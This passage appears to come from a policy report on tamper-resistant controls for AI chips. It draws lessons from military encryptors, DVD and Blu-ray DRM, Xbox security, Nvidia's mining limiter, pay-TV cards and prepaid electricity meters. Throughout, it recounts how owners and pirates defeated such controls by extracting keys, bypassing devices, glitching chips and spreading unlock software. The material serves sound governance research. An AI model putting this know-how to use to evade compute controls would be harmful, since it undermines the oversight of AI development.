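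The device can instead generate its own key pair inside the casing and give out only the public key. Somebody then has to keep a trustworthy list of genuine devices' public keys. Manufacturers can do this for ordinary customers. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party that monitors the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

Voluntary updates work for firewalls because a flaw threatens the company that bought the device, but they fail for chip controls, where a flaw may be worth money to the owner. Licences that specify a minimum software version can force owners to update. The device also needs rollback protection, a stored version number that prevents anyone from reinstalling older software. Petrie and Aarne discuss reassuring owners with a basic set of rules under which the chip could always run at reduced speed, whatever the rule-makers later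 decided. But the rule-makers could not fix a flaw in those basic rules without the owners' cooperation.

Loss reports fail for the same reason, and the "all OK" signal replaces them. Under the military system, a device counts as safe until somebody reports otherwise. With a hostile owner, a device has to count as lost once it stops sending the signal.

### What happens when the device breaks

A company whose firewall fails during the working day may prefer an unprotected connection to none. Some inline devices therefore have a fail-open switch, which joins the two ends of the cable when the device loses power. Failing open is reasonable if failures are accidental and the owner will repair the device quickly.

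An owner who wants to get rid of the device can make it fail. Under the European plans that Ross Anderson reviewed, a truck driver could have destroyed an incriminating smartcard with mains electricity and then driven legally for 15 days without one. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "fail-safe defaults" is the better guide here. It says that a system should deny access unless there is a positive reason to allow it, so a chip whose control has failed should stop, or at least slow down.

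However, stopping a chip because of a genuine malfunction is wasteful, and destroying it is worse. Suppose a cluster has 16,000 chips and each casing gives one false alarm in ten years. The operators would face 1,600 false alarms a year, more than four a day. If every alarm burned out a chip, they would lose a tenth of the cluster each year. A designer can reduce the damage by making a failed control only halt the chip until somebody replaces the control. The device would destroy the chip only on strong evidence of a break-in, preferably from several sensors.

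### Secrecy of design

Armies have good reason to keep the design of their equipment secret, because the enemy has to capture or steal a device before studying it, and everyone who holds one is under orders to prevent that. A manufacturer that sells its devices to potential attackers has no such protection.

Ross Anderson complained that the institutions taking part in ITSEC, a European scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, were used to evaluating military systems for NATO. An early attempt at criteria for smartcards had stressed keeping the chip's design secret, which he called "a relatively pointless goal given that attackers can buy microscopes". He put the price of a laboratory for reading out a smartcard's memory at about 150,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro), or much less with second-hand equipment. Many universities already had the equipment, and at least one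 taught undergraduates how to break the cards.

Military habit may be only part of the explanation, because his reference for the criteria lists five chip makers, including Motorola and Siemens, and chip makers have commercial reasons to keep designs secret. The complaint is still fair, since a certificate shows only that a product withstood the attackers its testers considered.

The tools have since become cheaper. O'Gara and colleagues mention scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them after manufacture. Modern chips have smaller features and more layers than a 1990s smartcard, so the relevant circuit is harder to find. This also makes it harder for a defender to find secretly added circuits.

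Secrecy can still delay attackers. Petrie and Aarne note that the makers of the highest-rated secure casings publish little about their defences, probably because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. Secrecy might also help a control that guesses a chip's workload from its power use and network traffic, because an owner who knows the method can adjust forbidden work until it passes. But Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could keep the method from a state, and some agreements would require openness anyway. They suggest storing the logs and running improved tests on them later, so that an owner who passes the current test would still risk being caught.

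### Binding the chip to the box

The rule against a second cable, which would bypass the device, shows how much more a designer has to build when the operator won't cooperate. On an army base, a security officer can enforce the rule by looking behind the racks. In a data centre whose owner wants the second cable, the chip itself has to be unusable without the device.

A simple version is an identity check. When the chip starts, it sends the box a nonce, and it runs only if the box returns the nonce signed with the right private key. O'Gara and colleagues call the general idea component pairing, in which parts compare identifiers and do not work in unapproved combinations. They propose it as a defence against the kind of assembly line reported in November 2023 to be rebuilding consumer graphics cards for AI data centres.

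An identity check prevents the owner from removing the box. But the owner could leave it connected to answer the chip's check and send the data by another cable, so the binding has to cover the data too. The box encrypts everything it passes to the chip, using a key it shares only with that chip, and the chip discards anything that does not decrypt correctly. The chip encrypts its output the same way, so a cable that bypasses the box carries nothing usable in either direction.

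For this to work, every port on the chip needs encryption circuits. Nvidia's H100 has them for its connection to the rest of the server, where they support confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues expect the fast links to neighbouring chips would need their own circuits. Even on the server connection, Nvidia would have to change the firmware so that the chip rejected unencrypted data.

Manufacturers can avoid much of this by building the interlock into the chip, because an attacker would struggle to change signals that never leave the silicon. This also protects the supply chain, since the factory makes the chip and its guarantee processor in the same process and nobody can divert chips before the processor goes in.

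A box added afterwards has neither advantage. The chip can already work without it, and a dishonest supplier could sell some of the chips before anyone fits the boxes. Petrie and Aarne propose putting the box and the chip in one casing, and describe a way to make the chip depend on that casing. The electrical properties of the conductive mesh in the walls vary slightly from casing to casing, and a circuit can measure them and turn them into a secret key. If the chip's firmware is encrypted with that key, cutting through the wall changes the measurements and destroys the key, so the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware.

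Petrie and Aarne see several weaknesses in this approach. Working out the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the casing also needs active sensors. The bigger problem is that many chips run the same firmware, so an attacker who obtains one readable copy, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, can use it to unlock all of them. Each chip's calibration settings would make a better secret, but an attacker who knew the tuning procedure could work them out again.

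Binding a chip to a box also makes repairs difficult. If nobody can change the binding, the chip becomes unusable when its box breaks, but a binding that the owner can change doesn't constrain the owner. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the closely related question of whether there is a secure way to replace broken hardware in a fixed group of chips.

### One box at two sites

Suppose a manufacturer sells the same box both for protecting its owner and for constraining its owner. The box encrypts and checks whatever passes between its two ports, and it erases its keys if anyone opens the casing. An army puts one on the line between two bases. An AI company has one beside each of a thousand chips, bound to the chip as described above, and each of the company's boxes also needs a new licence from a regulator every month.

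When the link fails at an army base, the duty technician calls the carrier and switches to a backup line that has its own encryptor. The army needs the link, so nobody has to ask whether the technician cut it. When a company loses the connection that delivers its chip licences, the cause may be an accident, or the company may have cut the connection after hearing that the next licence will impose stricter rules. The device cannot detect which, and it does not need to, because the chips run until their current licences expire and then stop. An outage of a day therefore usually has no effect, while a permanent one ends the work.

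When a box is damaged, the army technician takes a spare from the safe, loads the key and sends the broken box to a depot. The company's technicians also have spares, but a new box will not work with the old chip until somebody pairs the two. If the technicians could do that themselves, they could also pair the chip with an imitation box that approves everything. The manufacturer or the regulator therefore has to authorise the pairing, and the chip stands idle until then. If the box and the chip share a sealed casing, the company may have to write off both.

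Next, somebody at each site connects a second cable that bypasses the device. At the base, a clerk plugs in a modem to get around a slow approval process. An inspection finds the modem without any help from the encryptor, and the clerk is in trouble. At the company, an engineer runs a cable from the chip's spare port to another cluster. If the binding covers that port, the data is unreadable at the other end. If it covers only the port where the box sits, the cable works, and the box keeps issuing accurate certificates about the traffic that still passes through it.

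When the manufacturer discovers a flaw and publishes a firmware update, the army installs it as soon as it can, because an enemy might exploit the flaw. For the company, the flaw may be a way to run without a licence. Its engineers can compare the new firmware with the old to find out what the manufacturer fixed, then use the flaw on boxes they have not updated. The regulator can require the new version in the next licence, but the old licences may have up to a month left. The regulator would do better to get the update onto the boxes before anyone publishes the details, if the parties who must approve and audit the update can agree to that.

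The last case is a leaked key. When an army unit finds that its key has been copied, it reports the leak and both bases load a new key. The enemy may be able to read traffic it has already recorded, but not traffic sent under the new key. In the company's case, the most likely thief is the company itself, which will have opened one box in a laboratory and extracted the key before the casing could erase it. The company can then sign false certificates in that box's name or read the data that other chips send to the box. Nobody will report this, but the regulator may find out if the same identity turns up in two places or if an inspector asks to see that particular box. The regulator can then remove the box's public key from the list and make the other boxes generate new session keys.

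The worst leak would be of the regulator's key for signing licences, because every box would then accept forgeries. In the licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip holds the matching public key in memory that nobody can modify, so that the owner cannot substitute another. This also prevents the regulator from replacing the key after a leak. Petrie and Aarne propose requiring several signatures for updates. Requiring them for licences would help too, because a thief with one stolen key could not forge a licence.

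## What happened when manufacturers put limits on the buyers of discs, consoles and graphics cards?

Film studios, console makers and Nvidia have all limited what buyers can do with the products they own. None of the companies had to worry about a hostile state, but the people their products restricted also held the hardware. Those buyers could open it at home, take as long as they liked, and tell others what they found.

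### Discs

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that enforces a seller's conditions on a digital product after the sale. Ross Anderson's *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a chapter of his security textbook, describes the usual method. The seller encrypts the film or song and supplies the key separately, along with rules about what the customer may do. The customer's player decrypts the file and is supposed to follow the rules.

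The customer who may watch a DVD is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying it, so the player, unlike an army's encryptor, has no outsider to guard against. The player has to contain everything needed to decrypt the film, and it sits in the customer's home. A personal computer is worse for the studio because it can copy any file perfectly. Anderson writes that, to the seller, the computer's owner is the "enemy".

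The electronics industry introduced the DVD in 1996. Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so engineers added the Content Scrambling System (CSS) at the last minute. Its keys were only 40 bits long, to comply with US export rules. That allows about a trillion possible keys, but Anderson puts the effective strength at 16 bits, or about 65,000 keys, because the design was poor.

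Studios wanted each disc to play only in its own region of the world, but buyers preferred players that let them turn this restriction off. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market, which would please customers without being the one Hollywood's lawyers went after. A chip maker would face a similar conflict if it had to build a control into products it sells to the companies the control restricts.

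CSS also created opponents who had no interest in piracy. The DVD consortium required makers of player software to disguise their code. This ruled out players for Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read, so Linux users could not watch discs they had bought. DeCSS, a program that appeared in 1999, used the secret CSS algorithm, which a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, had worked out. Every disc and player already sold depended on CSS, which had no way to withdraw a leaked key.

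There is little sign in the studios' accounts of the ruin they had expected. A few refused to release their films on DVD for a year or two, then did so. Anderson reports that by 2008 Disney was making most of its money from DVD sales. The studios may still have lost some sales to copying, and they were lucky that sending a film to a friend took hours over the internet connections of the time.

### Revoking leaked keys

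The studios' next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), protected two competing high-definition formats, HD DVD and Blu-ray. Its designers used 128-bit keys and a standard cipher, and they planned for leaks. Each licensed player holds a set of secret keys, and each disc carries a block of data from which those keys can calculate the key to the film. When a player's keys leak, the licensing body changes the block on future discs so that the leaked keys no longer produce the right answer. (HDCP, a related system from Intel that encrypts video on the cable between player and screen, lost its protection in 2010 when somebody published the master key.)

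Keys for Blu-ray and HD DVD soon appeared on the internet, in January and February 2007, according to TechRadar's *Spanner in works for Blu-ray, HD DVD hackers*. CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), from a Princeton research centre, explains that by April analysts had taken enough keys from software players to decrypt every disc sold until then. The licensing body revoked the keys that month, although it had originally scheduled updates for every 18 months, according to CDRinfo.

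CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), posted on 18 May, reports that the updated protection was broken. The forum post *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007) claims that the software company SlySoft broke it a week before the discs reached the shops. If that is right, revocation did not protect the new films on any day they were on sale.

Revocation could protect only later releases, because nobody can alter the data block on a disc that has already been sold. CITP Blog points out that revocation's value depended on how quickly the licensing body, AACS LA, acted after each leak. If AACS LA had blacklisted the affected players at once, nobody could have used them to watch films, including people who had never copied anything. Instead, it had manufacturers distribute new keys in an online update before the new discs came out. The delay spared honest customers, but it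 also gave attackers those weeks to study the updated players.

Revoking the key of a single AI chip would inconvenience only one owner, so a regulator could do it the same day. But that would not undo anything the owner had already computed.

Neither disc format lasted as a way of distributing films. Anderson attributes this to fast internet connections, which let companies stream films from their own servers and cancel the accounts of customers who stop paying. Software companies have made a similar change, selling subscriptions to programs that run partly or wholly on the companies' servers, so customers no longer have a complete copy to crack. The equivalent for AI chips would be to keep the chips and rent out their computing power.

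### The darknet argument

Peter Biddle and three colleagues at Microsoft gave a general explanation for such failures in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant all the ways in which people pass copies to one another, from file-sharing networks to discs lent among friends. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of the people who get a widely sold work will also get it in a form they can copy.
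2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link them to one another.

A seller therefore gains little by strengthening protection against most customers. If a lock stops all but one of a million buyers, that one can supply copies to the others, who need no skill. The seller then has to compete with the free copy on price and convenience, and the lock makes the paid version less convenient.

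The darknet argument assumes that a copy is as good as the original and works without the protected device. Once somebody has decrypted a film, any screen can show it. But an owner who unlocks an AI chip gains only the use of that chip and has nothing to send to anyone else. A program that unlocks chips can be copied like any other file, so the argument applies to every chip limit that software alone can remove. It also applies to a finished AI model, which is why a regulator may care more about the first forbidden training run than the tenth.

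### Why game consoles lasted longer

Game consoles run only programs that the manufacturer has signed. A pirated game won't run on an unaltered console, so each of the pirate's customers also needs an altered machine. Console makers also have a strong reason to pay for good protection because, as Anderson explains, they subsidise the console and earn the money back on games.

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its hardware protection for more than twelve years. Its main chip had a built-in security processor. Pure Xbox (2026) mentions a 2019 talk in which the engineer Tony Chen described how his team had secured the console against the kinds of attack that worked on earlier models. Hackers had broken into the Xbox 360 by interfering with the processor's reset signal, but this did not work on the Xbox One.

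Microsoft also ran the online service through which people played against each other, and it could ban altered consoles, as it did with many Xbox 360s in November 2009. An owner who tampered with a console risked losing much of what made it worth having. Microsoft could enforce its bans without a secret inside the console, because the service ran on its own servers.

There was also less to gain from an attack. Since 2016, owners have been able to pay a small fee for access to a developer mode and run their own programs on an ordinary Xbox One. This gave hobbyists with motives like those of the Linux DVD users a permitted way to tinker. Many of the console's games also came out for the PC, where they were easier to pirate. Nobody can say how much of the twelve years was due to the chip and how much to the lack of interest in breaking it.

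In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a successful attack on the Xbox One at the RE//verse conference. TechSpot (2026) calls it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Gaasedelen used a voltage attack like the one Petrie and Aarne describe against Secure Boot, but had to time two disturbances in succession. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), he had to develop new tools to see what was happening inside the chip. The flaw is in the boot ROM, the first code the chip runs. This code is built into the silicon and cannot be changed, so Microsoft cannot fix consoles already sold. An attacker can run any software on them and decrypt their games and firmware.

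The damage to Microsoft is probably small. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) reports that the attack is limited to the original model and impractical for widespread use. KitGuru (2026) adds that it requires physical work on the console, so an owner cannot just download it. Microsoft has been selling the console's successor since 2020.

Twelve years would be long enough for an AI chip, which becomes obsolete much sooner. But Rohlf (2024), in an essay comparing AI chip controls to DRM, warns against taking reassurance from consumer devices such as the iPhone, whose security module has largely withstood attack. He argues that anyone trying to defeat an export control will invest far more than people invest in unlocking phones. The console record shows that a carefully designed chip can resist hobbyists and independent researchers for years, but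 it doesn't show that such a chip could resist a government.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

The closest precedent for a limit on AI chips comes from Nvidia, which makes most of them. In early 2021 people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network paid them for performing a repetitive calculation, and gamers could not get cards. On 18 February, a week before it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's drivers, the software a computer uses to operate it, would detect specific features of Ethereum's algorithm and cut mining speed by around 50 per cent. Miners could buy a separate line of cards with no display outputs.

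Nvidia also had commercial motives. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, notes that the mining cards sold at higher prices. Keeping gaming cards away from miners would also prevent a repeat of 2018, when cheap second-hand cards flooded the market after a mining boom ended.

According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, Nvidia told PC Gamer that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware prevented anyone from removing the card's limit on cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia had partly removed it by accident. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that a test driver lacked part of the throttling code. The cards accepted the driver because it carried Nvidia's genuine signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but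 people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Some of its checks still worked, and it ran only on Windows, whereas large mining operations preferred Linux.

In May 2021 Nvidia began shipping revised cards whose firmware refused drivers older than a specified version. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, under the label "Lite Hash Rate". Cards already sold were unchanged. The minimum driver version resembles the rollback protection that Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, lists among the features an AI chip would need for licensing through firmware. The first RTX 3060 cards lacked this protection against the leaked driver. An expiring licence would also have helped, because the leaked driver would eventually have stopped working.

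Miners found other ways round the limit, and they spread them as software:

- The limiter recognised Ethereum and little else. The day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported a test in which the card mined other currencies at full speed. Some miners later ran Ethereum and a second currency at the same time to use the card's whole capacity.
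- By August 2021 the mining company NiceHash had announced a way to reach 70 per cent of full speed, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* recounts.
- In early May 2022 NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most limited cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives 117 million calculations a second on an RTX 3080 Ti, up from 85 to 88 million, though some users of other cards saw no gain.
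- A later release brought the remaining models to 90 per cent, by NiceHash's own account in Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The limiter also attracted thieves. In February 2022 the group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data from Nvidia, including source code for drivers and firmware. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022) reports that the group demanded an end to the limit instead of money. Sims, in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm*, adds that the group claimed to be selling a bypass. Police apparently arrested members of the group before they could publish one. A control for AI chips would likewise depend on the manufacturer's own security as well as the chip's.

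The limit lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a method that needs no mining. On 13 October TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had dropped the limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this with its own RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed on a near-identical currency rose from 75 to over 103 million calculations a second. TechPowerUp suspected that Nvidia wanted to clear old stock, but PC Gamer found that implausible because hardly any miners remained to buy it.

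The limiter reduced many miners' earnings for more than a year, until a free download cancelled most of the effect without requiring miners to open their cards. This fits the darknet argument, since one group did the work and others copied the file. Rohlf wants the reverse for AI chips, with the resources needed for an attack rising at least in proportion to the number of chips.

Nvidia also had an easier detection problem than an AI regulator would. Smith explains that Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random reads from memory, so it is easy to tell apart from games and other calculations. He had not seen the limiter slow down anything else. A forbidden training run looks much more like permitted work. With a licence that counts operations, as in Petrie's off-switch design, the regulator does not have to recognise the program. But a count alone cannot separate forbidden work from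 permitted work, so honest owners need licences too.

Nvidia also used its drivers to block direct communication between RTX 4090 cards, which helps AI work that runs on several cards, and reserved the feature for data-centre products. The RTX 4090 hardware was capable of it, and *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) recounts how the start-up Tiny Corp reverse-engineered the driver and published a modified version in June 2024 that enabled it.

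Neither limit was built to withstand determined owners. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a similar warning about commercial on-chip controls in general.

### What the law added

Manufacturers also asked legislators for help. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and separately prohibits making or selling tools for doing so. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2001. Ordinary copyright law is aimed mainly at people who copy, but these rules also apply to a programmer who publishes software for copying protected films without ever having copied one.

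The law kept copying tools out of ordinary shops. The American company 321 Studios closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop selling its DVD-copying program. The law did much less against tools already online. Hollywood's lawyers obtained injunctions against websites that published DeCSS, and people responded by putting the code on T-shirts and into songs. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but he won his case on appeal in 2003. In April 2007, AACS LA and the film industry sent letters demanding that websites remove a leaked key, and many more people posted it in protest.

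Companies soon tried the law on products that had little to do with films. Anderson mentions attempts to stop customers from refilling printer cartridges or repairing their own devices. US courts have not always agreed, and in 2004 appeals courts rejected claims over garage-door remotes and toner-cartridge chips. A limit on how much a chip may compute does not protect a film or a song either, so a legislature that wanted to punish people for defeating such a limit would be wise to write a separate prohibition. Such a law might deter a company with offices and staff in the country, but it would not deter a foreign government.

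The law can also restrict whoever imposes the limits. In 1993 an English court convicted the director of a Scunthorpe software company under the Computer Misuse Act. The company's program froze unless customers regularly entered unlock codes, and he had used this to force payment of a disputed invoice. A regulator that can stop a company's chips by withholding a licence will need clear legal authority to do so, especially while the company is disputing the reason.

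## What do pay television and prepaid electricity meters show about permission that must be renewed?

A satellite broadcaster can cut off a viewer who stops paying, because the viewer's equipment needs a new key every few seconds, whereas a film studio cannot withdraw a DVD it has already sold. A prepaid electricity meter also runs on temporary permission, which ends when the household has used up what it paid for. Foster's planned operating licences and Petrie's off-switch would similarly require AI chips to have their permission renewed. Pay television and prepaid meters have operated in millions of homes, where customers held the equipment and some wanted to bypass its controls.

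### How a broadcast reaches only subscribers

A satellite sends the same signal to every dish below it. An operator that has bought the rights to a film only for Poland, or that wants to charge extra for a boxing match, therefore scrambles the picture and controls who can unscramble it. Engineers call this conditional access. As Anderson describes in *Copyright and DRM*, the earliest systems used analogue tricks such as inverting the picture from time to time, which anyone with an oscilloscope and some patience could undo. Systems of the late 1980s, such as the VideoCrypt system that BSkyB used in Britain, added cryptography and had three parts:

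- The operator's subscription system scrambles the picture and broadcasts short control messages along with it.
- A set-top box in the viewer's home unscrambles the picture.
- A smartcard, which the operator sends to each subscriber, plugs into the box and turns the control messages into short-lived keys, called control words.

Kuhn's *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* describes how VideoCrypt works. The box passes a 32-byte message from the broadcast to the card, which combines it with a secret master key and returns a 60-bit control word. VideoCrypt scrambles each line of the picture by cutting it at a secret point and swapping the two parts, and the box uses the control word to find the cuts. The box needs a new control word every 2.5 seconds.

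The control messages also carry orders to individual cards. Operators would have preferred to send each paying subscriber a regular permission, but the broadcast had room for only about ten messages a second, and reaching five million subscribers would have taken nearly six days. They mostly sent stop orders to the cards of people who had not paid. A card that received no order kept working, so some hobbyists built "blockers" that kept these orders from reaching the card. They could then cancel a subscription and go on watching.

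Because the unscrambling circuits were expensive, the operator put them in a box that would last for years. It put the secrets in a cheap card that it could replace after a break-in.

### The card war

Every set-top box tuned to a channel had to unscramble the same picture, so every VideoCrypt card had to return the same response to the same message. All the cards therefore contained the same master key, and a pirate who extracted it from one card could make copies for any number of customers.

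Somebody obtained one pay-television operator's master keys without touching a card, by buying a second-hand computer and recovering the deleted files on its disk, which contained the operator's whole subscription system. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a card but ignored the operator's commands to stop working.

Commercial pirates opened the cards in laboratories. In his 1998 study of tachographs, Anderson reported that these attacks had forced operators such as BSkyB to change all their cards about once a year, adding more expensive protection each time. The pirates had so far kept up. The research department of BSkyB's technology supplier grew from 60 to 200 people in four years. At the trial of a card forger, BSkyB claimed that forgery had cost it £30 million, and *Copyright and DRM* puts the company's losses at 5 per cent of revenue by the middle of 1995. Most of the pirate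 cards came by mail order from Dublin, where selling them was not yet illegal.

Operators could not simply replace the cards more often, because a new one cost several dollars per subscriber and subscriptions were usually less than $20 a month. Between card replacements, they bought forged cards, looked for small differences from the genuine ones, and broadcast messages that the cards ran as programs. If a calculation came out differently on a forged card, the card produced the wrong control word and the picture stayed scrambled. Anderson counts this among the operators' more effective tricks. Kuhn thought such tricks worked for only a few days and preferred better ways of managing keys.

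Some countermeasures had little to do with cryptography. One cable station advertised a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from legitimate viewers, so everyone who called was a pirate's customer. Operators also learned to wait until a pirate had driven out competitors before disabling his cards, because more customers would then be angry with him.

Other attacks left the card intact. The owner of a genuine card could record the control words for one programme, such as an episode of *Star Trek*, and publish them on a web page. Other people videotaped the scrambled broadcast, downloaded the control words and played the tape back through a set-top box connected to a computer. Kuhn called this common practice. Anderson regards it as a minor nuisance, since few viewers would buy or build the adapter. Sharing the keys live was only a proposal when Kuhn wrote, but it would have needed only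 24 bits a second. In 1995 Kuhn reconstructed scrambled pictures without a key by matching neighbouring lines. Doing this in real time required a university supercomputer then, but a personal computer could do it by 2000.

Pay television operators eventually gained the upper hand over forgers by putting secret encryption algorithms into the card's circuits. A forger then had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates, which only a handful of laboratories could do. Pirates got around an early card of this kind, BSkyB's tenth issue. Kuhn shows how they drilled two holes in the card, filled them with conductive silver ink to reach unused contacts, and connected their own processor in place of the card's. The card's special circuit still did the secret calculation, so each pirate device needed a genuine card.

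The pay television industry hired many of the capable laboratories as consultants, watched the rest and pursued the sellers. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse-engineer a Sky card. Sky's security consultants placed a spy in his Dublin office, and Sky brought a private prosecution when the British authorities would not prosecute him. Cary later absconded from an open prison, and Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

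Digital broadcasting replaced VideoCrypt and similar systems from the early 2000s but kept the smartcard, and pirates continued to clone cards. Pay television peaked in the United States in 2008 at 75 per cent of households. Netflix and other streaming services then drew customers away. These services check accounts on their own servers and need no card in the home.

### A meter with its own key

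Electricity companies couldn't move their product to a server. In the 1990s South Africa set out to connect millions of homes, many of them improvised houses without an address, whose owners could not get credit. Ross Anderson, a consultant on the project, describes its prepaid meters in *Monitoring and Metering*, another chapter of his textbook. A purchase works like this:

1. The utility gives each meter a number and a secret key. It calculates the key by encrypting the meter's number with a master key, called the vend key.
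2. The customer pays at a shop or cash machine, or by telephone, and gives the meter's number.
3. The vending system uses the vend key to work out the meter's key again. It encrypts an instruction such as "dispense 50 kilowatt-hours" with that key and issues the result as a 20-digit number, the token.
4. The customer types the token into the meter, which decrypts it, confirms that nobody has used it there before, and adds 50 kilowatt-hours to the credit.
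5. The meter subtracts what the household uses and cuts the supply when the credit reaches zero.

A neighbour's meter has a different key and rejects the token. The customer carries the message, as a chip's owner would in Petrie's design, and the meter needs no network connection. By December 2019, 68 million meters in 98 countries used the resulting Standard Transfer Specification (STS).

### Broken meters that gave free power

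Lightning destroyed many of the early South African meters, and the utilities refunded whatever credit customers said they had lost. Some customers then pushed live wires into their meters to imitate a lightning strike. One make of meter gave unlimited credit if the circuits under the token slot burned out, so destroying those circuits became a popular way to cheat.

Another make of prepaid meter went to maximum credit when the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Young people in Soweto noticed and began throwing steel chains over the 11,000-volt supply lines, which credited every meter in the neighbourhood. Nobody had tested the meters at low voltage, because the specification did not require it. The manufacturer nearly went bankrupt after 100,000 meters had to be removed and reprogrammed.

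In both cases the attacker needed no key. A design flaw exists in every device of the same make, so an attack that exploits it can spread as easily as a leaked shared secret, even when each device has its own key. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed security blocks on each chip, so that an attacker would have to find a flaw in each design.

Simpler mistakes also cost money. One make of meter stored only the last token's serial number, so a customer could alternate between two old tokens indefinitely. Another sold electricity by monetary value instead of by fixed quantity. Vending staff found they could set the price to almost nothing, which let the meter run nearly forever.

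A household can also run a wire around the meter. To find such theft, utilities compare the electricity delivered by a feeder, which might supply 30 houses, with the tokens sold to those houses. If the feeder delivers 9,000 kilowatt-hours in a month and the 30 households have bought 6,000, somebody is probably stealing. But customers hoard tokens, and meter readers lie about when they took a reading. Anderson thinks the comparison is useful for little besides giving investigators leads and checking the accounts.

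### The seller as the weak point

In the original design, each neighbourhood had a vending machine, usually in a shop, that contained the vend key for all the local meters. Thieves stole some of the machines and sold tokens in competition with the utility. Stopping one of these "ghost vendors" generally meant changing the key in every meter in the area.

The engineers responded by putting the shops on prepayment too. The machine's security chip held a credit balance that fell with each sale, and the utility sent a refill code only after the shop had banked the cash. Utilities later replaced the machines with a central server that issued every token. Eskom, South Africa's national electricity company, introduced its online vending system in 2008.

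A deadline in the meters' design gave utilities a chance to remove the remaining ghost vendors. Each token carries the time of its creation as a count of minutes since 1 January 1993. The STS Association, which looks after the standard, explains that the count has 24 binary digits, enough for about 16.8 million minutes, or nearly 32 years. On 24 November 2024 it would return to zero, and meters would reject new tokens as old. According to Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover*, a household that did nothing would lose its supply once its credit ran out. To prevent this, the utility had to issue special tokens that gave the meter a new key and a later starting date.

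Anderson describes the date limit as a compromise he came to regret, made to fit everything into 20 digits. e-mc2.gr's *Milestone for utility and municipality smart meter security* presents the counter as "a deliberate safeguard" that forces utilities to renew their keys. Whatever the intention, a stolen vending machine that held only the old keys was useless for a meter that had changed to the new one.

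The change affected about 70 million meters worldwide and 11 million in South Africa, according to Creamer Media's *Eskom reports initial success in avoiding prepaid meter catastrophe* (2023). Daily Maverick (2024) reports that residents at a September meeting in Eldorado Park, Soweto, unanimously rejected both new prepaid meters and the recoding of existing ones. Days before the deadline, municipalities still had more than 260,000 meters to convert, according to Creamer Media's *Midvaal says all electricity prepaid meters in its areas of supply* (2024).

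On 27 November, Eskom (2024) announced that it had converted all its 7.25 million prepaid customers. In the same statement, it counted about 5.5 million customers buying electricity under the new key and 1.7 million "zero buyers", who had a meter but bought no electricity. BusinessTech (2024) reported that Eskom's dashboard showed 1.9 million meters on the old key on the day of the deadline. These figures make the claim of full conversion hard to accept, but the change did turn about 400,000 zero buyers into paying customers. In Midvaal municipality, the share of customers who bought tokens rose from 85 to 90 per cent.

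Some of the remaining zero buyers may have had empty houses, but Eskom also mentioned bypassed and tampered meters in its statement. An expired key does not affect someone whose electricity no longer passes through the meter.

In December 2024 Eskom disclosed that intruders had used its central vending system to generate illegal tokens in bulk, for both old and new keys, and that it suspected its own staff. MyBroadband's *Eskom prepaid electricity system breached* (2024) notes that the company had built the system to end ghost vending. The new keys did not prevent the fraud, because the genuine system could issue tokens for any meter.

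Eskom (2025) reported in September that it had dismissed some employees and reduced the fraud to "very low levels". A year later, nobody knew how many forged tokens remained unused, and the meters would still accept them, according to ITWeb's *Eskom’s R30bn profit can’t outrun R6bn electricity theft*. Eskom lost about 6.6 billion rand in its 2026 financial year to illegal connections, tampered meters and illicit tokens combined. It is installing smart meters, which send data back and help it spot illicit tokens, but it missed its target of 800,000 for the year by 24 per cent. It has blamed earlier delays partly on violence against installers.

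### One secret for all, or one for each device

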